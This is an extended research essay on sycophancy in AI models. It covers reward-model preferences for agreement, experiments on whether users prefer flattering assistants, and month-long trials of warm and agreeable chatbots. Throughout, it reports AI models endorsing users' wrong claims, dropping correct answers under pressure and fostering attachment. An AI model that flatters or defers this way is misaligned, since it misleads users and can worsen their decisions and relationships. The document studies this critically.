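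*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) provides early evidence that raters do have such a taste. The researchers, mostly at the AI company Anthropic, took 15,000 pairs of responses that people had compared and had GPT-4 label them for 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of which response people had preferred. The effect was modest, since no single feature changed a response's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points. Being truthful also made a response more likely to be preferred.

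In another experiment, Sharma and colleagues showed crowd-workers a user's misconception with two replies, one that explained the mistake and one that supported it. The supportive reply was strong, because the researchers had used a model of human preferences to pick it from 4,096 attempts. The workers usually preferred the truthful reply, but less reliably for difficult misconceptions. They didn't hold the misconceptions themselves and couldn't look anything up, so those who chose the false reply had probably been persuaded rather than flattered. Their choices are poor evidence that people want sycophancy, and suggest instead that people can want the truth and fail to recognise it.

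How the assistant disagreed also made a large difference. The reward model used to train Anthropic's Claude 2 scored the sycophantic reply higher than a bare correction 95% of the time. When the correction explained why the user was wrong, it usually scored higher than the sycophantic reply, and even on the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic reply scored higher only 45% of the time. Optimising against this reward model increased some forms of sycophancy and reduced others. Sycophancy was also present before reinforcement learning began, so this stage of training can't have been its only source.

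In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) graded whether each user's claim deserved agreement, because a preference for agreement does no harm when the user is right. They studied three sets of human preferences, including the one Sharma and colleagues had used. The table gives the percentage of comparisons in which people preferred the more agreeable response, minus the percentage in which they preferred the less agreeable one.

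| Source of preferences | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (crowd-workers) | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena (votes by the public) | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment (annotators in five countries) | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

The overall preference for agreement is weak, and much of it is for agreeing with people who are right. That undermines the simple explanation that raters teach assistants to flatter because people like flattery. The figure of +23.4 is still worrying because it comes from moral and interpersonal questions on Chatbot Arena. Anderson and colleagues fear sycophancy most on such questions, and Chatbot Arena, a public website where people vote on replies to their own messages, is the closest of the three to ordinary use. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that people favour agreement more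 when they judge replies to their own prompts. If so, training on users' thumbs-up ratings would produce more sycophancy than training on paid raters' judgments.

Some sycophancy comes from how AI models are trained and deployed rather than from users' tastes. Companies increasingly use AI models as judges in training. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had one write grading instructions for various values, and its instructions for supportiveness penalised responses that "challenge the user's position". The researchers picked 20 values likely to cause this problem and trained a small model on each. It agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time on average, against 36.9% when the instructions favoured the opposite value. In a separate test of 14 models, placing a one-paragraph profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 points. Sycophancy in an assistant therefore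 doesn't prove that its customers want it. Its makers might remove some of it, perhaps without any users missing it, by rewriting a few instructions or handling user profiles differently.

### Where the argument could fail

Competition should make assistants steadily more flattering only if users always like more flattery. If they like it only up to a point, competition should push companies to that point and no further. Participants in Conlon and Schwardmann's study enjoyed an assistant less when it was more sycophantic than usual, and the complaints that made OpenAI withdraw its April 2025 update also suggest a limit. The amount of flattery users like most could still be well above what is good for them.

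People also choose on qualities other than agreeableness. In the data that Bhattacharjee and colleagues studied, the preferred and rejected responses were equally agreeable in about 40% of comparisons for HH-RLHF, 52% for Chatbot Arena and 70% for Community Alignment, so something else decided those comparisons. A candid assistant that is also more accurate or better at writing code could win many customers who don't particularly want candour.

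Another assumption is that people keep liking praise. Anderson and colleagues doubt that momentary boosts add up to a better life, partly because people get used to pleasures, and people may get used to praise too. If users tire of it after three months, a company that tracked six-month retention would learn to be more candid than one that tracked thumbs-up ratings, and would gain customers as a result. If users instead come to depend on praise, measuring for longer would give companies even more reason to flatter them. Ratings collected minutes after a chat can't distinguish these possibilities.

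The fourth step also holds only if nearly everyone who leaves a candid assistant stays away and nobody pays for what it offers. Suppose that each month 5% of a candid assistant's users switch to a flattering rival and 3% of the rival's users switch back. From an even split, the candid assistant's share of the market would fall to 37.5% and settle there. If nobody ever came back, it would lose half its users in about 14 months. The outcome therefore depends heavily on how many people try flattery, tire of it and return. A smaller share could be enough if one company sold both versions, as with the opt-in mode that Anderson and colleagues propose, because the candid version wouldn't have to support a business of its own.

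Competition doesn't seem to have made assistants behave alike so far. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models without any user profile and found rates of inappropriate agreement ranging from 0.2% to 48%, with some of Anthropic's Claude models close to the bottom. The test used invented users and included some older models, so it can't show what customers notice or which way the market is moving. But such a wide range would be surprising if candour quickly made products fail.

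## Which assistants people prefer right after using them

Competition can reward flattery only if users enjoy it. Several research groups have had people talk to assistants that differ in how readily they agree, then asked them within minutes what they thought of the assistants. Sycophantic assistants scored higher in some experiments and slightly lower in others, but the researchers compared them with very different alternatives, so the results don't necessarily conflict.

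### Being told you were right

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, published in *Science* in March 2026, reports three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in one of four personal disputes taken from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Forum users had decided that the person asking had behaved badly in all four. Each participant read one reply, which either endorsed their actions or disapproved of them. In the third experiment, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it for eight turns with an AI model that either took their side or didn't.

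Participants rated the endorsing replies 9 to 15% higher in quality and said they were 13% more likely to return to the same source with similar questions. They also trusted its competence and integrity 6 to 9% more. On a seven-point scale, endorsement raised quality ratings by 0.64 and 0.90 points in the two imagined disputes but by only 0.46 in the live chats. People discussing their own conflicts, who had most reason to want an ally, were therefore less swayed than people imagining someone else's, although the two set-ups differed in other ways.

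People who had discussed a real conflict with the endorsing model were 25% more convinced that they had been right and 10% less willing to repair the relationship. Yet many participants described sycophantic models as "objective", "fair" or "honest". Like Bernheim and Rangel's pedestrian, those participants were acting on a mistaken belief, so their high ratings can't show that they wanted flattery for its own sake.

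Participants in these experiments didn't compare the two kinds of reply side by side, and the alternative to endorsement was outright disapproval. The researchers left out a neutral version after finding that people often took neutral replies as approval. The experiments therefore show that people like being told they were right more than being told they were wrong, but not whether they prefer a flattering assistant to an ordinary one, or to one that sympathises before it disagrees.

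In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, 500 American adults each described a personal situation they wanted advice on and had three short chats about it, with sycophantic, neutral and challenging versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o labelled only A, B and C. Asked to choose directly among the three, 54.6% chose the sycophantic version, compared with the third expected by chance. The rest split fairly evenly between the other two. Neither the topic nor the order of the chats made a detectable difference.

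People who picked the sycophantic version tended to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. They were no more likely than the others to say their choice gave the most useful advice. People who picked the challenging version were more likely to say theirs gave the most objective advice. Many people seem to have chosen a pleasant conversation rather than better guidance. That isn't obviously a mistake, particularly after only three turns, when they could tell whether they felt understood but couldn't know how the advice would turn out.

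The neutral version was also less agreeable than an ordinary assistant. Because AI models tend to affirm users by default, the researchers removed any validating language from its replies in a second step. Participants could not choose GPT-4o as it normally behaves. The vote therefore shows that most participants preferred some affirmation to almost none, but not that they wanted more than they already get. Still, 45% chose one of the less flattering versions, which would be a large share of any consumer market.

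### Adding flattery to an ordinary assistant

*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* compared four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. One had no special instructions, one put accuracy and independent judgement ahead of agreement, one was mildly sycophantic, and one was strongly sycophantic. Each of the 200 participants discussed three policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should become standard, with one randomly assigned version. A separate test measured how often each version ended up with the correct answer to factual questions when a simulated user kept arguing for a wrong one.

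| Version | Correct answers after pressure | Respect, compared with default | Satisfaction, compared with default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 81.9% | −0.78 | −0.64 |
| Default | 59.6% | 0 | 0 |
| Mildly sycophantic | 44.7% | −0.07 | −0.17 |
| Strongly sycophantic | 8.7% | +0.03 | −0.12 |

On five-point scales, participants rated the independent version clearly less respectful and less satisfying than the default, and trusted it 0.52 points less. None of the differences between the default and the two sycophantic versions was statistically significant. Making the default assistant more flattering would have brought a company no measurable benefit and made the assistant much less reliable.

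Because the participants were discussing matters of opinion, they never saw that loss of reliability, and their ratings don't show that they would knowingly accept wrong answers. The experiment could also have missed a small benefit from flattery. Only about 50 people rated each version, so the margin of error on each difference in ratings was roughly a quarter of a point or more. The default's average satisfaction rating was already 4.41 out of 5, which left little room for it to rise.

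People still rated their satisfaction with the independent version at 3.76 on average, well above the middle of the scale, and exchanged about as many messages with it as with the others. In a second study, 198 other people used the four versions for feedback on two complaint emails, one about a wrong pair of headphones and one about noisy neighbours. The independent version led people to add about 15 words to their drafts, compared with 9 for the default, but an AI grader found no real difference in the quality of the final emails. Asking people to give up some satisfaction makes sense only where the assistant serves them better, and short complaint emails may be too easy for it to do so.

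Conlon and Schwardmann tested extra flattery on many more people, 1,500 in all. Participants chatted with GPT-4o or GPT-5.2 for about three minutes before making each of several economic decisions. In some chats the model had ordinary instructions, and in others it also had instructions to help people feel confident about the way they were leaning. With the added instructions, 77% of the model's arguments supported the participant's leaning, up from 62% without them. After each chat, participants said whether they wanted the same chatbot or a different one for a later decision. The researchers acted on one of these answers for one participant in every hundred, so the choice could affect which chatbot a participant got.

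On average, people asked for the same chatbot 65% of the time. Extra sycophancy lowered that by 1.5 percentage points, with a plausible range from about a 3-point fall to no change. It also lowered ratings of usefulness by 0.07 points and of enjoyment by 0.03, on five-point scales. Effects this small wouldn't matter much to a company, but they make it very unlikely that more flattery noticeably increases demand. Using GPT-5.2 instead of the older GPT-4o raised demand by 5.6 percentage points, a much larger effect than any change in flattery had on these users.

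It is less clear whether participants objected to the flattery itself. The more sycophantic chatbot also mentioned fewer objective facts and gave the correct answer less often on tasks that had one. Several of those tasks paid a bonus for being close to the correct answer, so flattery that replaced information could cost participants money. They may simply have noticed that the chatbot was less helpful. If so, the result is encouraging for decisions where poor advice is easy to spot, but less so for other decisions. Conlon and Schwardmann also did not include a chatbot less sycophantic than the ordinary one, so they could not test whether people would welcome more candour.

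### Disagreement and tone

Participants gave the independent version of GPT-5.4-mini low marks for respect even though its instructions told it to be respectful. They may have resented the disagreement itself or only the way it was expressed. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot tell which, because their instructions changed both at once. The difference matters commercially because a company can make an assistant more polite, but it can't remove disagreement without giving up candour.

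*Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (Isley, Gaebler and colleagues, 2026) used posts from the same kind of Reddit forum, along with replies that told the poster they were in the wrong. An AI model rewrote each reply to be more *receptive* without changing its verdict. A receptive reply shows willingness to engage with the other person's view, for example by acknowledging it and looking for common ground. Two hundred people each compared five pairs of replies.

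Rewriting comments by human forum members raised their quality ratings by 1.50 points on a seven-point scale, while rewriting replies by AI models raised theirs by only 0.13. Participants also said which author they would rather approach with a problem of their own, on a scale from −2 for the original to +2 for the rewrite. The average was 0.99 for human comments and 0.20 for AI replies. The AI replies probably gained less because they were already fairly receptive, since across all the posts the rewrite's advantage was smaller when the original was more receptive.

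For comparison, people in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* gave ratings 0.46 to 0.90 points higher when told they were in the right. A better tone can therefore raise ratings more than a favourable verdict when the original is as blunt as a Reddit comment. But participants in the experiment by Isley and colleagues were judging replies to a stranger, and someone whose own behaviour is being criticised may care more about the verdict and less about the tone.

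One of the *Science* experiments gives some reason to think so. It varied both the verdict and the style of the replies, half of which were warm and human-like and half neutral and machine-like. The verdict changed how people rated the reply's quality and whether they wanted to return, while warmth had no detectable effect on either. However, warmth is different from receptiveness, since a friendly reply can still ignore the user's side of the story.

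Making an assistant more receptive can also make it side with the user. Isley and colleagues described each conflict to a model twice, once in the user's voice and once from an outsider's point of view. They scored how often the model blamed the user less when the user told the story, counting ties as half, so 0.5 means no favouritism. Instructing the models to be more receptive raised Claude Sonnet 5's score from 0.47 to 0.56 and Gemini 3.7 Flash's from 0.49 to 0.54. When the models first wrote their own answer and then revised its wording, the scores were 0.48 and 0.50, and the replies still became much more receptive.

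So an assistant can be both candid and tactful if it reaches a judgement before choosing its words. This two-step method may also avoid part of the penalty for the independent version, but how much is unknown because none of these experiments has tested it on people hearing criticism of themselves.

### What else people reward

An assistant that flatters more usually differs from its rivals in other ways too, so the price people put on it doesn't reflect flattery alone. The four assistants in the study by Kirk and colleagues were versions of an AI model from Meta's Llama family. Two of them had extra training on preferences people had expressed two years earlier. An AI grader scored these two as more sycophantic than the base model, and participants offered an average of $0.43 and $0.33 a week more for them.

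The 43 cents comes from hypothetical bids for whole models, so it doesn't isolate what people would pay for flattery. The extra training had also made replies longer, more specific and more relationship-seeking, meaning more inclined to treat the user as a friend. Length alone could explain a lot, since each additional 100 characters in a first reply was associated with 1.57 times the odds of participants choosing it.

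The researchers also estimated how much each trait went with higher ratings on a 100-point scale, holding length constant. Multiplying each estimate by the change in that trait gives a rough idea of what people were rewarding.

| Trait | Change with extra training (ten-point scale) | Rating points per point of the trait | Estimated gain in rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specificity | +0.46 | 4.88 | 2.2 |
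| Sycophancy | +0.50 | 2.25 | 1.1 |
| Relationship-seeking | +0.63 | 1.11 | 0.7 |

The two specially trained versions scored about 6.9 points higher than the average of the other two, so sycophancy would account for roughly a sixth of their advantage and specificity for a third. These shares are approximate because they are based on correlations and the traits are hard to separate. Still, they suggest that a candid assistant could compete by being more specific, since one extra point of specificity would make up for the loss of two points of sycophancy. For example, users could prefer a tutor that explains exactly what is wrong with an essay's second paragraph to one that calls the whole essay wonderful.

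### Ratings in everyday use

In nearly all of these experiments, researchers chose the assistants and paid people to try them. Ordinary users pick their own topics and rate a conversation only when they feel like it. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study led by Anthropic researchers, examined more than 500,000 exchanges with the company's assistant, Claude, that users had marked with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025.

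They used an AI model to flag conversations with "disempowerment potential", of three kinds. The assistant might leave the user with false beliefs, make moral judgements on the user's behalf, or take over actions that ought to express the user's own values. In the last kind, for example, an assistant might write every message someone sends to a romantic partner, choosing the emojis and how many hours to wait before replying. In a separate sample of 1.5 million conversations, even the most common kind of severe case appeared in fewer than one in a thousand.

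Conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm of any kind received a higher proportion of thumbs-up ratings than average. When the transcript suggested that the harm had actually happened, ratings depended on the kind of harm. Users who seemed to have adopted a false belief still gave higher ratings than average, but those who had acted on the assistant's judgement or scripts in ways that didn't reflect their own values gave ratings well below average. Some users who had sent messages drafted by the AI later wrote that "it wasn't me".

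A person can see that a message damaged a relationship but may not be able to tell that a belief is false, which is the usual problem with credence goods. Part of the pattern, though, comes from the method, because the researchers often identified harmful actions by users' expressions of regret, and people who say they regret a conversation are unlikely to give it a thumbs-up.

The higher ratings for flagged conversations are also weaker evidence that users like flattery than they first appear. Users didn't see a more candid response from Claude, so they may have been rating the help rather than the deference. Writing a text message for someone who asked for one isn't necessarily sycophantic. People who rate conversations may also differ from those who don't. The researchers considered whether some topics attract better ratings, but found a consistent pattern across topics.

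Sharma and colleagues also tested whether a *preference model*, another name for a reward model, had learned this taste. They wrote 360 prompts designed to draw out disempowering replies, generated 32 replies to each, and used one of Anthropic's preference models to choose among them. Choosing from more replies made the selected reply neither much more nor much less likely to be disempowering. The model had been trained to favour honesty and harmlessness as well as helpfulness, which may have offset the influence of users' thumbs-up ratings.

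### Personal advice and other questions

Flattery did best when people wanted advice about their own lives. It made no clear difference in discussions of public policy and did slightly worse in economic decisions. One possible reason is that someone describing a fight with a sister has their self-image at stake and gets no bonus for the right answer, while someone estimating a tax bill mostly wants the number. In the experiment by Conlon and Schwardmann, people were keener to consult the AI about complex tasks and tasks with a correct answer, and less keen to consult it about moral ones.

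But the experiments differed in the comparison assistant as well as the subject. Those on personal advice compared the flattering assistant with a disapproving one or one stripped of validation, while those on policy and economic decisions compared it with an ordinary one. No experiment here varied both the subject and the comparison assistant, so it is not yet clear how much of the difference in preferences comes from each. People might have preferred an ordinary assistant to the flattering one for personal advice too.

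Bhattacharjee and colleagues analysed preference datasets that each cover many subjects, which allows a partial check of whether people want agreement most on questions they care deeply about. If they do, the preference for agreeable replies should grow with the stakes. On Chatbot Arena, the gap in favour of the more agreeable reply rose from 7.8 percentage points when little was at stake to 16.3 when a lot was. Among HH-RLHF's crowd-workers it fell from 12.5 to 2.9, and among Community Alignment's annotators it stayed close to zero.

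Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that these groups had different roles. Visitors to Chatbot Arena pick whichever reply they like, while annotators in a study of human values may think harder about which reply is right. This fits the conjecture by Shapira and colleagues that people favour agreement more when the question is their own. The datasets also differ in their questions and in the models that wrote the replies, so this explanation remains a guess.

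### A preferred level of flattery

To reconcile these results, Conlon and Schwardmann propose that users may like flattery up to a certain level, which economists call a "bliss point", and that existing assistants may already be close to it.

Suppose that flattery runs from 0 to 10 and that

satisfaction = 100 − 2 × (flattery − 6)²

An ordinary assistant at 6 scores 100, a sycophantic one at 7 scores 98, a neutral one at 3 scores 82, and a disapproving one at 1 scores 50. The same tastes can therefore make flattery look very popular in an experiment that compares the sycophantic assistant with the neutral or disapproving one, and slightly unpopular in an experiment that compares it with the ordinary one.

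The curve is also nearly flat around its peak. Reducing flattery from 6 to 5 lowers the score by only 2 points, while reducing it to 1 lowers the score by 50. If real tastes have this shape, a company could make its assistant somewhat more candid with little change in its ratings. Flattery could also rise from 6 to 7 with just as little effect.

Several findings fit the idea that users have had enough flattery. The independent version of GPT-5.4-mini scored well below the default, and the sycophantic versions scored no higher than the default. Conlon and Schwardmann also sent the opening messages from their experiment to 102 other AI models from 17 companies. All of them gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it, but none was as one-sided as the deliberately sycophantic chatbots, and one-sidedness has not trended upward since 2024. If each extra bit of flattery won customers,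 the models should have become steadily more flattering. But bad publicity or scruples could also have kept companies from making them more flattering, so the lack of a trend doesn't prove that users have had enough.

It is also hard to tell whether satisfaction rises with flattery and then falls, or rises and then levels off. The ratings of the four GPT-5.4-mini versions fit both patterns equally well. If satisfaction levels off, users' ratings would give a company no reason to stop adding flattery. The best evidence of a decline is the small one that Conlon and Schwardmann measured, but the missing information could explain it.

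People may also prefer an assistant's default behaviour because companies put great effort into it, whereas researchers change it with a few paragraphs of instructions. Any such change might make the assistant a little clumsier, whether it adds flattery or removes it. Kirk and colleagues saw something similar when they gave a model instructions describing the user. Its ratings fell 3.6 points below the base model's, largely because its replies became shorter. Their specially trained models avoid this problem, and among those, people preferred the more sycophantic ones. But the base model was a small one from 2024, and it may have started out less sycophantic than people like.

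Even if satisfaction does peak at some level of flattery, that peak would be an average across users. Suppose 55% of users are happiest at 8 on the flattery scale and the other 45% at 3, and satisfaction falls off in the same way around each group's favorite level. The single assistant with the highest average satisfaction would sit at 5.75. It would score about 90 with the first group and 85 with the second, and both groups would be happier with an assistant set to their own favorite level. Researchers who tested small changes around 5.75 would find that average satisfaction fell in either direction, and might conclude that the market was already giving people what they wanted, even though almost half would prefer a much more candid assistant. The split vote among the 500 people who tried three styles suggests that tastes do differ this much, although people who pick a challenging assistant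 after three turns may not want to keep using it.

Finally, people may like the current level because they are used to it. By 2026 most participants had probably spent months with assistants that usually agreed with them, so one that kept objecting would have seemed odd as well as unwelcome. If habit explains the preference, it would shift as assistants changed, and users might come to like a more candid assistant if a company made it so gradually.

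## How preferences change over weeks of use

If people like the current level of flattery only because they are used to it, a few weeks with a different assistant should start to change their taste. Users could also revise their first impressions, since jokes and compliments that charm someone on the first day may be tiresome by the twentieth. Either change would support the market argument. But a user might enjoy an assistant less over time and still find it harder to give up.

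### Liking and wanting

Psychologists call the pleasure of an experience *liking* and the pull towards having it again *wanting*. The two usually rise and fall together, but one can change without the other. The best-known account of how this happens comes from research on drug addiction, which Robinson and Berridge (2024) review in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*. In early experiments, rats that had lost nearly all the dopamine in certain brain regions still liked sweetness but no longer wanted it. They never ate or drank of their own accord, yet they reacted to a sweet solution in their mouths with as much pleasure as other rats.

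Robinson and Berridge argue that addiction develops in vulnerable people when repeated drug use makes the brain's motivation system overreact to reminders of the drug, without making the drug more enjoyable. In a ten-year study they cite, people who developed alcohol use disorder wanted alcohol more over time, while their liking for it stayed high and stable.

Robinson and Berridge proposed the theory to explain drug addiction, so applying it to chatbots is a big step. They now think something similar happens in some people with compulsive gambling or binge eating, but they say most people who take drugs may never develop it. Survey answers about missing a chatbot also don't measure dopamine.

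The distinction is still useful without the brain science, because willingness to pay may measure wanting better than liking. In *Lusting while loathing* (2010), people who had failed to win a prize were willing to pay more for it than people who had won it, but were also more likely to trade it away once they got it. The amount someone bids for an assistant can accurately reflect how much they want it but poorly predict how much they will enjoy it.

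### A month with warmer and colder assistants

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest test of whether liking and wanting separate in AI users. For this trial, which is separate from *PRISM-X*, the researchers recruited 2,028 British adults, chosen to match the census on age, gender and race, to talk to an AI model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

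The models differed in how *relationship-seeking* they were. A relationship-seeking model jokes, expresses emotions, claims to have had experiences, and shows interest in getting closer to the user. This trait is distinct from sycophancy, but the two tend to go together. On a standard measure of sycophancy, the models scored 36.9% when set to be less relationship-seeking than any in the trial, and 88.6% when set to be more relationship-seeking than any in the trial.

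The researchers adjusted the models by changing their internal workings instead of giving them written instructions. An AI model represents a conversation as long lists of numbers while it produces a reply. The researchers compared thousands of pairs of replies, one friendly and one impersonal, and computed another list of numbers, called a *steering vector*, that captured the difference. Adding this vector to the model's own numbers made the replies warmer, and subtracting it made them colder. They used −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1 times the vector, where 0 is the ordinary model. In a test with simulated users, requests to change style partway through a conversation barely affected strongly steered models but shifted models that relied on written instructions by about four points on a ten-point scale.

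Each participant kept the same randomly assigned setting all month. Half discussed emotional and personal matters and half debated British policy. The table compares the two warm settings with the two cold ones, on scales from 0 to 100.

| Measure | Average lead of the warm models | Change over the four weeks |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the AI was | 7.4 | The lead fell from 11 to 4 |
| How helpful it was | 0.2 (not significant) | No clear change |
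| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | 6.0 | Rose with all models, and faster with warmer ones |
| Feeling connected and understood | 10.3 | Fell with all models, and faster with warmer ones |

The warm models' lead in engagingness shrank as their ratings fell by 0.17 points per session and the cold models' ratings rose by 0.19. Slightly more than half of the change therefore came from people growing more interested in an assistant they had at first found dull. Boredom with a repetitive paid task can't explain this rise, which supports the idea that people partly prefer what they are used to. If both trends continued linearly, the lead would disappear after about 12 more sessions, but it could just as well level off at three or four points.

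Appeal peaked at the moderately warm setting of 0.5, and people liked the warmest model less. This is the "bliss point" pattern that Conlon and Schwardmann proposed for flattery. Kirk and colleagues also scored 100 AI models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that relationship-seeking had risen by nearly one point a year on a ten-point scale. The typical 2025 model matched a setting of about 0.28. Companies that followed users' ratings would therefore have made their assistants a little warmer, but would have had a reason to stop at around 0.5.

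### Attachment without benefit

People grew more attached to the AI as they enjoyed it less. On average, their sadness at the end of each week's conversations grew by about 2 points a week. At the end of the month, people who had used a warm model rated their likelihood of seeking AI companionship in the future 5.8 points higher than those who had used a cold one, after adjusting for their answers at the start. Kirk and colleagues found no such difference a month later in a separate group who talked to an AI only once.

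The researchers also looked for attachment in participants' behavior. They told participants that the servers were about to shut down and offered them a last conversation to say goodbye. 44% said goodbye, even though it took extra time and their pay was fixed. The moderately warm model received the most goodbyes, but the coldest model also received quite a few, so warm and cold models didn't differ significantly overall.

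To see how these changes combined in individuals, the researchers sorted participants by whether their liking and their sadness at stopping had each gone up or down.

| | Wanted it more | Wanted it less |
|---|---|---|
| **Liked it more** | 45.2% | 13.8% |
| **Liked it less** | 23.0% | 18.1% |

The most worrying group is the 23.0% of participants who came to want the AI more while liking it less, a figure that includes people who used cold models. Kirk and colleagues estimate that one extra person falls into this group for every 23 who use a warm model instead of a cold one, which implies rates of roughly 25% with warm models and 21% with cold ones. Most of the group would therefore probably have ended up there with a cold model too. The increase was larger among people who discussed emotional topics with a warm model, with one extra person in every 11 compared with people who debated policy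 with a cold one.

The sorting is also rough because it uses only the direction of each trend, so a tiny drop in liking counts as much as a large one. Most of the rise in sadness came in the last week, when participants knew they were about to lose access. In *Lusting while loathing*, being denied something made people want it more and like it less, so the end of the trial may have pushed some participants into this group.

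Warm models produced no detectable gain in emotional or social health compared with cold models. The researchers combined standard questionnaires into one score for emotional health, covering wellbeing, depression and anxiety, and another for social health, covering loneliness and social contact. The difference in emotional health was almost exactly zero, with a margin of error of 0.05 standard deviations, and the difference in social health was also too small to distinguish from zero. Warm models left people in a slightly better mood straight after a chat, but this benefit faded over the month.

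Because the models were randomly assigned, this is good evidence that four weeks of extra warmth did people little good. It is harder to say whether they would have been better off without daily AI conversations. To examine this, Kirk and colleagues compared them with people who had only one session. After a month, those who had discussed emotional topics every weekday had about the same emotional health as the single-session group, and those who had debated policy were doing slightly better.

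However, the researchers didn't randomly assign people to one session or a month of them. People who sign up for 21 sessions may be more disciplined, be more curious about AI, or have more free time than people who sign up for one. These differences could affect how they fare over the following month, and adjusting for their health at the start doesn't remove them. For the same reason, the finding that the odds of saying goodbye were twice as high after a month as after a single session doesn't prove that the extra sessions caused the increase. Even a randomised comparison would have left some doubt, since a month of paid daily conversation also gives people a routine and some money.

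### Three weeks of agreement

A second trial varied how sycophantic the AI was. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* reports this three-week study of 1,364 American adults, along with the choice experiment with 500 people. The researchers randomly assigned participants to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or to no AI. Those with an AI had 12 conversations with it about personal matters. The researchers chose topics on which agreement could do harm, such as refusing to help someone or neglecting sleep.

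People felt more understood by the sycophantic AI than by the neutral one from the start, and the difference grew. They consistently found its conversations more helpful, felt better after them, and were more inclined to act on its advice. By the end, they were nearly as willing to take a personal problem to it as to close friends and family. That shift appeared early and persisted, so it doesn't look like a dependence that builds week by week.

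People using the sycophantic AI rated their satisfaction with their real social lives at an average of 5.51 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.70 for people using the neutral AI. They spent no less time with others. The researchers think the AI raised the standard these users held other people to. People with the neutral AI felt 0.56 points better understood by the humans in their lives than by the AI, while the gap was 0.13 for people with the sycophantic AI. In the researchers' statistical model, this narrower gap accounted for about 41% of the difference in satisfaction. But they didn't vary the gap separately, so something else could have caused both the narrower gap and the lower satisfaction.

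A difference of 0.19 points is small, and social satisfaction was one of several exploratory measures rather than a main outcome. General mood and wellbeing didn't differ between the versions. But even a small loss would weaken the market argument, because users would have no obvious way to notice it. Someone who finds a dinner with friends slightly disappointing is unlikely to blame a chatbot they used earlier that week, and may even use it more.

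### Where the two trials disagree

Over the weeks, people in the British trial felt less understood, most of all with warm models, while people in the American trial felt more understood, most of all with the sycophantic one. The appeal of warmth also faded, but the appeal of agreement didn't.

The simplest explanation is that a simulated personality loses its appeal faster than agreement does. The personality may soon become repetitive, and the model's claims to feelings and experiences may seem emptier each time. Agreement responds to what the user says, so it can feel fresh whenever they bring a new problem. The American trial also used a different AI model, had fewer sessions and covered only personal topics, whereas half the participants in the British trial debated policy. The questions differed as well. Kirk and colleagues asked once a week and combined feeling understood with feeling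 connected to the AI and believing it was aware of one's thoughts, while the American researchers asked after every conversation. Nobody has yet varied warmth and agreement separately within one long trial, so the explanation remains a guess.

The disagreement matters because a cold assistant isn't necessarily a candid one. People in Britain grew to like the relationship-avoiding models, but those models were formal rather than critical. The challenging version in the American trial, which pointed out flaws in people's reasoning, is much closer to a candid assistant, and it showed no sign of catching up in popularity. In three weeks, people may learn to do without a chatbot's jokes and simulated feelings but not to enjoy being contradicted. They may also need more time to find out that unwelcome advice was right.

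### Heavy use and changing preferences

OpenAI and MIT ran a four-week trial of ChatGPT with 981 people, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025). They varied whether people typed or spoke, how expressive the AI's voice was, and whether conversations were personal, impersonal or on any topic. None of these variations had a significant effect on loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the AI or problematic use. All participants had to chat for at least five minutes a day, but those who chose to use ChatGPT more did consistently worse on these measures.

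Heavy use of ChatGPT may have harmed these people, or they may have already been lonely and turned to it for company. They might have been lonelier without it. Either way, heavy use was a poor sign that someone was doing well. A company that judged its product by time spent would have counted these heavy users as successes.

Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, went back to the same 981 people to see whether their preferences had changed. Before and after the month, participants said whether they would choose an AI to talk to about personal issues, and separately whether they would choose a human. The share choosing AI rose from 25.4% to 31.9%, and the share choosing a human fell from 82.1% to 76.5%. The change depended on what people had talked about:

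| Assigned topic | Would choose AI, before | Would choose AI, after |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% | 43.2% |
| Anything | 24.9% | 34.4% |
| Impersonal | 20.2% | 19.0% |

The topics were random, so personal conversations probably caused the rise. A month of them seems to have changed whom people wanted to confide in, but it had no detectable effect on how lonely they were. The 981 were also the more committed of the 2,539 people who enrolled. Many dropped out, and the researchers excluded others who skipped daily tasks or used ChatGPT very little, so people who tired of it quickly are probably missing from these figures.

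This change may have come from people discovering that AI was better at listening than they had thought, rather than from dependence. In two other experiments, Shi and colleagues had people discuss an emotional experience for five minutes with either an AI or a stranger. Afterwards, 70.1% of those who had talked to the AI said they would choose an AI next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a stranger. The AI group also rated the AI as more supportive than they had expected, including those who had originally asked for a human. Five minutes is hardly enough to form a habit, and people have a good reason to want more of a product that turns out better than they expected.

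However, learning and attachment should look different over time. Someone who is learning that an assistant is good should enjoy it more or feel better served by it as the weeks pass. That fits the 45.2% in the British trial whose liking and wanting rose together, but not the 23.0% whose wanting rose as their liking fell.

### What continued use can show

Fading enjoyment is encouraging for anyone who trusts the market to reward AI that serves long-term interests. A company comparing the warm and cold models would have found the warm ones 11 points ahead on the first day but only 4 points ahead after a month. A month-long test is far easier to run than a study that follows users for years to see how their lives turn out. After a month, a less charming assistant that was better at its job might have been ahead, particularly as users never found the warm models more helpful.

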